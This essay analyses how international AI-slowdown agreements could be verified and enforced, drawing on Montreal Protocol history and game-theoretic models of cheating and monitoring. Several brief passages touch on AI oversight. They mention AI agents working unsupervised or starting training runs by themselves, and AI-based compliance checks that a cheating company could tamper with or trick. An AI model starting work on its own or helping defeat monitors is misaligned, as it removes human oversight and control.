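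Countries differ in size, which made it easier to reach the tipping point at which joining was better than staying out. The Montreal Protocol could take effect only when countries with at least two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it. The early members included the United States, Japan and most of Western Europe, so a country that stayed out was already cut off from the largest markets.

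Members of the ozone treaty threatened to restrict trade with countries outside it, and they never had to carry out the threat. Such threats are hard to believe because trade restrictions usually hurt the countries that impose them too. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that this one was believable because of "leakage". If members had kept trading freely, production would have moved to countries outside the treaty and undone their cuts, so they had their own reason to restrict trade.

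China and India faced the trade restrictions and the offer of money at about the same time, so we cannot tell from their decisions which mattered more. South Korea and Taiwan are clearer cases. South Korea, a large exporter of cars and electrical goods, joined in 1992 and never asked the Fund for help. Taiwan could not join because it is not a member of the United Nations, and it received nothing from the Fund. It still stopped using new CFCs in 1996, on the timetable for industrialised countries, most likely because it depended on exports. For economies like these, the threat to trade seems to have been enough.

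### What the money added

Payments lower the tipping point. If a fund in the example covered 4 of the 6 that a country saves by staying out, the country would do better to join once 55 others had joined, instead of 65. Payments also made the threat of trade restrictions easier to defend. Barrett points out that the money kept developing countries from losing by joining, while the restrictions made them worse off if they refused. Without the money, rich countries would have been threatening poor ones over damage that rich countries had mostly caused.

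Victor thinks that few developing countries would have joined without the Fund. By the late 1990s it had approved programmes in 98 countries, which accounted for 95 per cent of consumption by eligible countries. It paid for factory conversions and for small government offices that tracked imports and reported the figures. This was the kind of help with capacity that Chayes and Chayes had in mind.

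The Fund also gave the other members something to withhold. When countries failed to report their data, the Implementation Committee first tried requests and discussion, which worked only where reporting was easy. In harder cases, governments reported their data once they risked losing access to the Fund.

The treaty also needed a way to make rich countries pay. In the 1999 article, Barrett argues that payments do little by themselves when an agreement needs enforcing. In this case they shifted the difficulty from getting industrialised countries to cut their own emissions to getting them to finance cuts elsewhere. India's insistence on tying developing countries' duties to payment helped, because if donors stopped paying, those countries would have an excuse to stop complying.

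Shared values played some part. According to Victor, the rich democracies complied with the treaty largely because of pressure at home. Their voters feared cancer, campaigners could expose a government that fell short, and courts could enforce the laws that implemented the treaty. Most of these countries stopped using CFCs ahead of schedule. Public opinion did not put the same pressure on the Chinese government, which had other reasons to comply. An agreement could therefore begin among countries with similar values and extend to others through money and trade.

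### Russia misses the deadline

In 1987 the Soviet Union negotiated a concession that let it count CFC factories already in its five-year plan. By late 1994, after the Soviet collapse, it was clear that Russia, Ukraine and Belarus would miss the 1996 deadline. Moscow was short of money and had less control over the factories than before, and smugglers were selling Russian CFCs in the West.

The Multilateral Fund could not help, because none of the three states was a developing country. They were supposed to pay into the fund, but none did. Russia, the largest producer of the three, would not even supply estimates of its output, and diplomatic pressure made no difference.

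Then the Global Environment Facility (GEF), an international fund for environmental projects, offered to pay much of the cost. It required Russia to go through the non-compliance procedure first, so the Implementation Committee could review Russia's plans and check its progress before the GEF released the money. Western governments also signaled unofficially that they might restrict trade. Russia produced the data and eventually a plan that others could verify. Barrett puts more weight on the threat to trade, which was "more implicit than explicit", and Victor puts more on the money. Because Russia faced both at the same time, neither can prove which mattered more.

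Russian production fell from 118,000 tonnes in 1990 to about 12,000 in 1998. Some of that fall would have happened anyway as Soviet industry broke down. The last factories stopped at the end of 2000, five years late.

The managerial view explains this breach well, since Russia had not signed intending to cheat. But it doesn't fully explain Russia's return to compliance, because talks achieved little until Russia stood to lose money. That money had to come from outside the treaty, which in 1987 had made no provision for a superpower that could no longer afford to comply.

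### The return of CFC-11

By 2010 the treaty's members had banned the production of new CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, for almost every purpose, and they were reporting output close to zero. Old foam and refrigerators still leaked the gas, but scientists expected the amount in the air to fall a little faster each year. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. They calculated that annual world emissions had risen by roughly a quarter, or 13,000 tonnes (plus or minus 5,000). The most likely explanation was that someone was making CFC-11 again.

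In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, using monitoring stations on the islands of Jeju, South Korea, and Hateruma, Japan. The stations recorded spikes of the gas when the wind came from eastern China. The team used weather models to work out where the air had been and how much CFC-11 it must have picked up. They estimated that eastern China had emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, plus or minus 3,000 (one standard deviation), so there was about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lay between 4,000 and 10,000. Most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

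Eastern China accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the worldwide rise. The stations could not detect emissions from most of the world's land, so the rest of the rise may have come from elsewhere in China or from other countries.

Meanwhile, many of the Chinese foam makers questioned by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials at first said the illegal production they had found was too small to explain the rise in emissions. But they inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen to 5,000 (±1,000) tonnes a year, no higher than before the rise. World emissions fell by 18,000 (±6,000) tonnes between 2018 and 2019.

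The Fund had agreed years earlier to pay China about $54 million to stop using CFC-11 in foam. The payments helped lawful companies change their methods but did nothing to stop others from using it illegally to cut costs. No one imposed trade sanctions, and the treaty's members never formally found China in breach. China seems to have cracked down mainly because the violations were exposed, though it also had future payments and a reputation to protect. It did so during a trade war with the United States.

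The episode is weaker evidence of how the treaty would handle deliberate cheating by a government. There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered or approved the production, and China gave up little by stopping it. If the CFC-11 had come from a state programme that mattered to the leadership, a graph in *Nature* might not have been enough to end it.

### The record so far

A UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. American scientists ranked the Antarctic hole of 2025 as the fifth smallest since 1992, though the weather affects its size from year to year. The combined threat to ozone from HCFCs peaked in 2021, about five years earlier than expected. But emissions of several minor CFCs rose between 2010 and 2020, probably in part because the treaty lets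 factories use some CFCs as raw materials for other chemicals, and some of the gas escapes.

In 2016 the treaty's members agreed in Kigali to an amendment that cuts hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. More than 160 members, including the United States and China, have ratified it.

Many of the same governments did much worse with the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, under which industrialised countries promised to limit their greenhouse gases. In 2006 Canada, a rich democracy with strong courts, was emitting 28 per cent more than its target, and it later withdrew. Kyoto's main penalty was a tougher limit in the next round, which a country could avoid by refusing to take part or by demanding a generous limit first. Barrett contrasts this with penalties that other countries can impose. The ozone problem was also far easier to solve, because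 CFCs were a small part of the economy and fossil fuels powered most of it. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the difference was due to the treaties' design, but it does show that similar values were not enough to ensure compliance.

### What a cheater could gain

The companies that made CFCs were also the best placed to make their replacements, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one they lost. An AI company that cancels a training run has no equivalent product to sell instead. If safer systems could do the same work, companies would have such a product, and governments might then accept a slowdown as easily as DuPont accepted the end of CFCs.

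The military stakes were also tiny. Armed forces used halons to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but the treaty let them keep and recycle their existing stocks. No state expected a decisive military advantage from making CFCs in secret, and the people who secretly made them in China got cheaper foam. A few hundred million dollars was enough to persuade two of the world's largest countries to close their CFC factories. A government that thought frontier AI could make it the dominant military power would demand far more in return for holding back, and its rivals might be unable to provide it.

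## Could rivals check each other's AI development?

Scientists traced illegal CFC-11 to eastern China because the gas drifted across the sea, whereas an AI project releases nothing so distinctive. A large data centre gives off heat and uses a lot of electricity, but it looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Some limits on AI are easier to check than others, depending on what they restrict. Governments could cap the number of chips a country owns, or the amount of computation in a single training run. They could also ban research into better methods, or stop companies from using AI systems to do that research. Inspectors can count chips, but a new training method can be harder to detect because it may be only a few lines of code.

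### A draft treaty

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, would cause human extinction, so they want to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. Their treaty is far stricter than the slowdown Amodei proposed, but it is useful because it specifies what inspectors would check.

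The draft measures a training run by its floating-point operations, the basic steps of arithmetic that chips perform.

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |

Companies also could not use more than 10²³ operations to further train a model that existed before the treaty. These limits are below what companies were already using in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

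The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to keep the chips in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters and register them with the treaty's technical body. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and factories that inspectors could not monitor would stop making the chips. Sixteen H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with a small unmonitored cluster would be slow.

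That protection would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²³ in two years and less than 10²² in a little over four. Sixteen unmonitored chips could then train it in a week. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or possible to train with much less computation.

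The draft places looser controls on AI systems that do research themselves. In August 2025 its authors did not think existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so they focused on preventing the training of better ones. They warned that if more capable models already existed when a treaty began, governments would also have to monitor how people used them, which is more intrusive. By July 2026 employees of the frontier companies were saying that full automation of AI research was close, so a treaty signed now would probably need that monitoring.

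The procedure for inspecting suspected secret sites has a more basic flaw. Once the treaty's Executive Council unanimously approved an inspection, a country would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. But the council's first members would be the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection of itself, which no member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can do.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all this at once. They describe a path in six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation. The first stage consists of a joint declaration by the two leaders and research on verification. The second adds secure communication channels, yearly confidential disclosures about the most important AI systems, and advance notice of large training runs. In the third, the two countries negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and in the fourth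 the treaty takes effect. The last two stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully. The incident channel that Trump and Xi announced in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but their announcement included none of the disclosures.

### Why honest governments refuse inspectors

A government that is keeping its promises can still have good reasons to keep inspectors out. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance often also see things their own government could use in a war or an arms race.

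In their model, one state watches another that might arm in secret. A deal lasts only if the watching state is likely enough to detect secret arming to deter it, but does not learn so much that it would gain more by exploiting the information than by keeping the deal. Suppose that cheating stops being worthwhile once inspectors would catch 60 per cent of breaches, but that any inspection able to catch more than 40 per cent also reveals where the watching state could strike. No level of inspection is then acceptable to both states, although both would prefer a deal to an arms race. If a better sensor raised the 40 per cent limit to 70, any level between 60 and 70 would work.

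The model implies that a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. With perfect monitoring, the watching state would learn of a breach immediately and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so it would lose nothing by signing. In the model, rivals fail to agree because inspectors also pick up other information.

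Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Saddam Hussein's palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing the weapons programmes also managed his personal security. Meanwhile, the United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

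Democracies have also resisted inspection. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". The naval powers could still limit battleships because spies and reporters could see them being built. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere and at any time, then decided it could not accept the same inspections itself. The INF Treaty became possible after negotiators designed narrower checks, including a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the design of a permitted one.

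Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases are therefore important, but the figure does not measure how much of that spending this problem caused. The INF case also has another explanation. Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals' objections to inspectors mainly protected waste and incompetence under Gorbachev, who wanted a deal anyway. A government's willingness to be inspected may depend partly on how much it wants the agreement.

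### What inspectors would learn in an AI laboratory

An inspector who reads training code to see whether it uses a banned method also learns the method, whereas an inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one. The finished model is an even greater risk, because a thief who copies its files has the whole product. Inspectors in a data centre might also see work for the armed forces or the intelligence services.

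American companies are ahead, so they would probably reveal more technical secrets during inspections. The Chinese government is more secretive, so it might fear exposing more about the state. AI inspectors would also need immunity from anti-espionage laws. Many German drug inspectors refuse to visit China because its anti-espionage law is so vague, according to a German industry association cited in the trade publication Pharmaceutical Technology, though the authorities had not arrested any Western drug inspector for spying.

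A training method stolen during an inspection is worth less while the agreement bars both countries from using it, but it becomes valuable if the agreement collapses and the race resumes. So the less confident a government is that the agreement will last, the more dangerous inspections will seem.

### Counting chips and monitoring data centres

The least revealing approach is to track the hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into checking that declared chips are used as their owners claim and that nobody has a large number of undeclared ones.

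New chips are fairly easy to track because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced processors, only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and three firms supply the high-speed memory. China is developing its own chip industry, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too.

It is harder to find chips that companies have already sold. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals and concluded that the search for hidden chips is the first part to fail as dangerous models need less computing power. They cite figures from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but found the buildings for only 15 per cent. Epoch AI used public sources and looked only for large sites, so intelligence agencies could probably find many more.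 Even so, Scher and colleagues think smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

Satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more. At the efficiency that Scher and colleagues assume for their sixteen-chip cluster, 10,000 H100s could reach the draft treaty's main limit of 10²⁴ operations in a little over a day. A site too small for satellites to spot reliably could therefore still break the limit quickly.

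A register of chips gives away little more than their location and number. To learn what the chips are doing, inspectors could measure electricity use, record the data that passes between chips, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results match. A rerun needs the company's code and data, so it would have to take place on computers that both governments had helped to secure. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends building AI data centres away from other computers and from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors see fewer unrelated secrets.

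Much of this technology is at an early stage. Baker and colleagues warn that, until researchers make substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the chip-based checks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) tests its method on simulated data for lack of real measurements. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (November 2026) uses real measurements from an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device for recording everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The device would make it harder to smuggle out the results of secret work but would not directly prevent the work.

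*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as ready to use, though it takes a lot of staff and leaves gaps between visits. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying other methods while enforcing American export controls. One of them, which is new but not intrusive, estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to answer a signal. But Beijing might distrust a tool that Washington had developed to keep chips out of China.

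### Rival inspectors inside the laboratories

The AI Frontiers commentary *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) argues that a slowdown doesn't have to wait for better technology. It proposes placing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies of both countries. The inspectors could walk around offices and data centres, question employees, and have read-only access to internal messages, code and records of chip use. Much of the evidence already exists, according to the commentary, because most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes.

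These inspectors could check limits that nobody can verify by counting chips. To check a limit on using AI to build AI, they could examine the jobs that use the most computing power and see whether those jobs were meant to make models more capable. They could also check how long AI agents work without human supervision, and whether an AI has started a training run by itself. To check a limit on post-training, in which a company trains an existing model further to improve skills such as coding, they could measure how much more capable the model has become.

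Companies would be giving a foreign government almost everything they know. The authors reply that these secrets already leak, since employees change jobs and describe breakthroughs on internal chat, and foreign states can bribe staff or hack into the company. This is partly convincing, but stealing secrets is slower and riskier than reading them with permission, and a thief may get only some of them. While American companies are ahead, Chinese inspectors would also learn more than American ones, so Washington would in effect be giving up part of its lead in exchange for the slowdown. That might help persuade Beijing, but it gives Washington a strong reason to refuse.

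The paper also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads. But negotiators designed those inspections to limit what the visitors learned, and the Americans at Votkinsk stayed outside the missile factory. An arrangement like the August proposal would have seated them beside the missile designers.

No rival powers have tried anything like this with AI. The evaluators working inside Anthropic are a milder test, because they do not report to a hostile government. Inspectors would also have far too much material to read. The commentary suggests that they could search it with the company's own AI agents or with trusted outside ones, but a company that was cheating could tamper with its own agents. Inspectors can visit only the laboratories they know about, so the commentary, too, relies on tracking chips to find hidden projects.

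### Checking research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance with a ban on some kinds of AI research.

| What the measures cover | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, spying, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared organisations that could do banned research | 12 | Resident auditors, automated review of code, advance registration of research plans |
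| Known chips | 5 | Checking training runs for new methods, monitoring what people use models for |
| The spread of dangerous models and methods | 3 | Better security for models and algorithms |

Five of the 28, including all three in the last row, could make a government more confident that its rival was complying, although they are not verification in the usual sense.

Scher considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering the best ways to find secret projects. Governments could use both immediately. The US financial regulator pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for the whistleblower's family. Whistleblowers need not reveal much beyond the breach. But Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many people are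 involved in a violation and how loyal they are. An engineer on a secret Chinese state project would probably risk more by speaking out than an American counterpart would.

Scher favours automated checks for declared organisations. An AI could read all of a company's code and tell inspectors only whether the company broke the rules. This might ease the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because no foreign official would have to see the code. Both governments would still need to know that the check ran every time and that the company could not trick the AI, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee either.

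Some AI research uses so little computing power that it would be hard to detect. According to a study that Scher cites, researchers developed about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. That is below the draft treaty's sixteen-chip limit. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need a big cluster to test them. Inspectors could then look for unfamiliar methods in the training code. Scher guesses that a legal ban would cut frontier AI research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, because most people and companies obey the law, but calls this figure speculative.

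A ban is easier to check while people do the research. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, so governments could keep track of many of them. A secret project that used AI systems as researchers would need few human experts, so there would be fewer people to interview or to report it. Scher therefore considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI systems that can do research well exist before the agreement. People object less to constant surveillance of an AI than of a scientist, which helps a little.

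Several weak checks together can deter cheating better than one. Suppose that whistleblowers, spies and chip records would each detect a secret project 40 per cent of the time. If their failures were independent, at least one would detect it 78 per cent of the time, and the penalty needed for deterrence would fall from 2.5 times the gain from cheating to about 1.3 times. But a well-guarded project might avoid all three, so the real improvement would be smaller. Scher warns that a government could also use the added surveillance, such as employee monitoring and search warrants, for political repression at home.

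### How much trust is still necessary

Verification can largely replace trust in a rival's intentions, but the inspected government still has to trust that the inspectors will not misuse what they learn. An international body could reassure both sides by reporting only whether each had complied. However, the infiltration of the inspection teams in Iraq shows why a government might doubt such a body's independence.

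The two governments don't need to share political values for any of this. The Soviet Union admitted American inspectors while it was still a one-party state. But a government that normally guards its secrets would have to make an exception, which is easier if the limit needs little inspection. Washington and Beijing could begin by declaring their largest data centres and capping the computing power in them, as the naval powers began with battleships. Such a cap would only indirectly restrict automated AI research, which was the main concern of the employees who signed the July letter. To limit that research directly, each government would have to let the other see what AI systems were doing inside its laboratories.

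The two governments could test each other's willingness to allow checks by each opening one data centre to the other's inspectors before they agree on any limit. A refusal would not prove that a government planned to cheat. American officials wrongly concluded from Iraq's refusals that it was hiding banned weapons.

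## Could a breach of an AI limit be answered in time?

Finding a secret AI project achieves little if it is too late to respond. The United States could safely spend six years disputing the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk. The most serious objection to an AI limit is that a single breach might bring a permanent advantage, leaving no later chance to punish the cheater.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states the objection mathematically by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Suppose that a nuclear first strike has a probability *π* of destroying the enemy's weapons before the enemy can use them. If it works, the attacker wins a prize *V*. If it fails, retaliation does damage *D*, and the attack costs *I* either way. Striking pays only if *V* is greater than

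(*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*

If *I* is 1 and *D* is 100, a strike with a one-in-ten chance of success is worthwhile only when the prize is above 910. With a nine-in-ten chance, a prize of about 12 is enough. Missile submarines are hard to find, which keeps *π*, the chance of success, low, so both sides can wait. The paper argues that a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental work at least as well as the best people, has no equivalent of those submarines. The first country to build an obedient AGI would dominate its rival in every field, and losing control of one would ruin both countries.

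### The argument that a pause is impossible

In 2026 some critics took the objection further and argued that no rational government could agree to a pause. A rival's secret project might look just like permitted safety research until it succeeded, so inspectors could never be confident that the rival was complying. The critics argued that a government that cannot estimate its chance of being cheated should choose the action whose worst outcome it would regret least. They concluded that the government should race, because the worst outcome of pausing is losing to the rival for ever.

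This argument leaves out the possibility that a government races and loses control of AI. It would regret that at least as much as pausing and losing to its rival, so the rule about regret gives it no reason to race. If nobody can yet control such a system, a secret breach ruins the cheater too. Waiting may also reduce the danger by giving researchers time to learn how to control more capable AI. The critics reply that nobody can reliably measure whether this research is succeeding, and that a pause favours whichever government is most reckless. Both points make a pause riskier, but they don't show that it is irrational.

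The critics also ask too much of inspectors, who can deter a breach without being certain to find it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) shows that analysts also disagree about whether a lead in AI would be permanent. Some worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defence. Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to copy any breakthrough quickly. But a government that wrongly believed its rival was about to gain a permanent advantage might still attack in a crisis.

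### A window that shrinks during a pause

The time a government would have to respond to a breach depends on how fast the cheater could move. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that leads in AI and a follower six months behind. The follower does its own research and also picks up methods the leader developed, a process Gan calls diffusion. In the main example, diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and initially accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress.

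If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, and its own slow research has to cover the last stretch. It therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice the six months by which it was behind. In a simplified version where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the catch-up time is the original lag multiplied by

(1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*)/*u*

where *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research. A *u* of about 3.9, which means that diffusion provides 80 per cent of the progress, makes the multiplier 2.

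Now suppose both countries pause. Neither trains more capable models, so the gap between them stays the same. But companies keep installing chips, and Gan assumes their total computing power doubles every six months. In the model, four times the computing power makes research twice as fast, so the potential speed of a secret project doubles every year. The later the follower starts to cheat, the less time it needs to catch up. If it starts in month 24, it needs only 5.74 months.

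Gan uses "response window" to mean the time the leader has to act. A treaty that gave inspectors ten months to find a breach would be adequate at the start of the pause but useless a year later, when the follower could catch up in 8.61 months.

### When monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth

Gan then asks whether both governments would keep the agreement and pay for enough monitoring. Each government values survival at 1 and control over how AI is used at 4. They split that control equally if both pause or both race. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do. Developing AI reduces a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing reduces it by 0.2. Joint restraint is therefore worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2, or 2.5, to each government. By the same method, a successful secret breach is worth 3.2, an open race 1.0, and pausing while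 the other side advances 0.6.

If inspectors find a breach in time, the other side restarts its own development and the cheater gets only the value of an open race, 1.0. A successful breach is worth 2.2 more than an open race, and keeping the agreement is worth 1.5 more. Cheating is therefore worse on average than complying if its chance of success is below 1.5/2.2, or 68 per cent. To deter it, inspectors need only a 32 per cent chance of finding the breach within the response window. This low standard protects the other side only by deterrence, because a government that miscalculated and cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

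As the window shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to keep a 32 per cent chance of success. Gan measures their effort as the rate at which they would find a breach in progress. The required rate is 0.383 (the natural logarithm of 2.2/1.5) divided by the length of the window in months. Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement, and Gan assumes that monitoring reduces this gain by 27 times the monthly rate. Neither country will therefore accept a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056 findings a month. At that rate inspectors need a window of at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

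| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

An open race is worth 1.00, so in month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for the monitoring they need by then. They start to prefer racing at month 18.9, although neither has cheated and the leader is no further ahead or behind than before. Even before then, the agreement is only one possible outcome of the game, because both governments will race if each expects the other to.

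### What lengthens or shortens an agreement

Gan varies the example in many ways, including these.

| Change to the example | Last month in which both would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader takes two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
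| The rivals are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The rivals are equal, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

In Gan's model, the pause lasts 36 months. A follower that began to cheat after month 31.8 could not catch up before the leader restarted on schedule.

Safety research helps because it raises the value of the agreement but not the value of a breach. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty requires the follower to match the leader's safety research, the simulated risk of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause falls by about a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10 per cent risk in the game, which raises the value of joint restraint from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months.

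Equal rivals have less time to answer a breach. A follower that relies on copying slows down as it approaches the leader, but one with as many chips as the leader can rely on its own research, which does not slow down. It catches up in 4.4 months even if it starts six months behind, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the two countries are also equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the agreement can last only if a small lead is not enough to win.

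This gives some support to Anthropic's view that an American lead would help negotiations, since the lead gives Washington time to respond. But the lead could also make China more tempted to cheat. If the leader expected 60 per cent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower would gain less from the agreement, and both would keep it only until month 2.9.

In Gan's formulas, how long an agreement lasts also depends on how much the governments value control. If both valued it twice as highly, at 8 instead of 4, the critical window would lengthen to 8.9 months and the agreement would last only until about month 11. If both valued it at 2, a successful breach would be worth no more than keeping the agreement, and neither government would need to be deterred. A government that dreads its rival's political system will probably value control highly. Opposed values can therefore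 make an agreement much shorter without ruling it out.

None of the dates is a forecast. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, and the cost of monitoring is also invented. Several other inputs, such as the follower's lag and the time it needs to catch up, come from a forecasting group's judgments. The model assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and treats being overtaken as the decisive loss. Yet in the main example, a leader that waited out the full 36 months while the follower cheated would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

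The model counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. If inspectors learned the leader's methods and passed them on, more monitoring would spread those methods faster and shorten the window it was meant to protect. The direction of Gan's result is more reliable than the numbers, because a secret project with more chips will run faster. Governments could gain time to respond by limiting the number of chips as well as what companies do with them.

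### The five-year pause in Plan A

Gan wrote the model partly to test Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a group of AI forecasters, published in July 2026. The plan describes year by year what the group would like to happen. In it, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the aim was to spread over about a decade what might otherwise happen in one year.

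Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a deal meant to work without trust. The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, track down the old ones, and move them all to data centres that each side can audit. The forecasters expect the governments to find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculate that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

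Plan A's five-year pause is much longer than any of Gan's agreements, but computing power grows more slowly during it. The plan assumes growth of roughly 1.3 to 2 times a year in the late 2030s, while Gan's example assumes fourfold growth. In the middle of the plan's range, computing power would grow about tenfold in five years, which takes only 20 months in Gan's example. So on this rough comparison, the pause would end at about the point where Gan's agreement stops being worthwhile. The pause also comes when AI is far more capable. In Gan's model, the best AI of that period makes research ten times as fast as the AI available at the start does, which would make a breach much quicker.

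Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, also objects to the growth in computing power before the pause. The plan allows computing power to grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, partly because some safer kinds of AI need more chips. The forecasters estimate that ten times as many chips would make AI improve itself about five times as fast. By 2033, changes that would once have taken a year could take two weeks. By 2040 they could take less than a day, so inspectors who needed a few days to detect a breach would be too late.

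Davidson would rather stop building chips and chip factories first and let AI improve slowly through better methods. Those methods could leak to secret projects, and the resulting systems might be harder to understand. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but points out that governments can add chips later far more easily than they can persuade anyone to destroy them. *Additional research for Plan A*, from the AI Futures Project, accepts that a version of the plan based on limiting chips would be easier to enforce.

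The plan's supporters do not regard secret cheating as its greatest weakness. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal at about 20 per cent. A colleague puts the chance that the deal breaks down or seriously degrades within ten years at about 50 per cent. These are personal estimates, but they suggest that the agreement could fail even if inspectors did their job well.

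### Resuming development

The simplest answer to a breach is to start developing AI again. This involves no attack, and a government can prepare for it by keeping its research teams together and its chips ready. A one-month delay in restarting shortens Gan's agreement from 18.9 months to 14.8.

This threat is believable only if the injured country would rather race than keep waiting. In Gan's main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6. Gan also tries the much higher risks of the forecasters' own scenario, in which a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The leader would then prefer to wait even after discovering a breach, so no amount of monitoring could deter one. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers the risk of racing, so the threat becomes believable after 6.1 months, and the agreement can then last until month 10.4.

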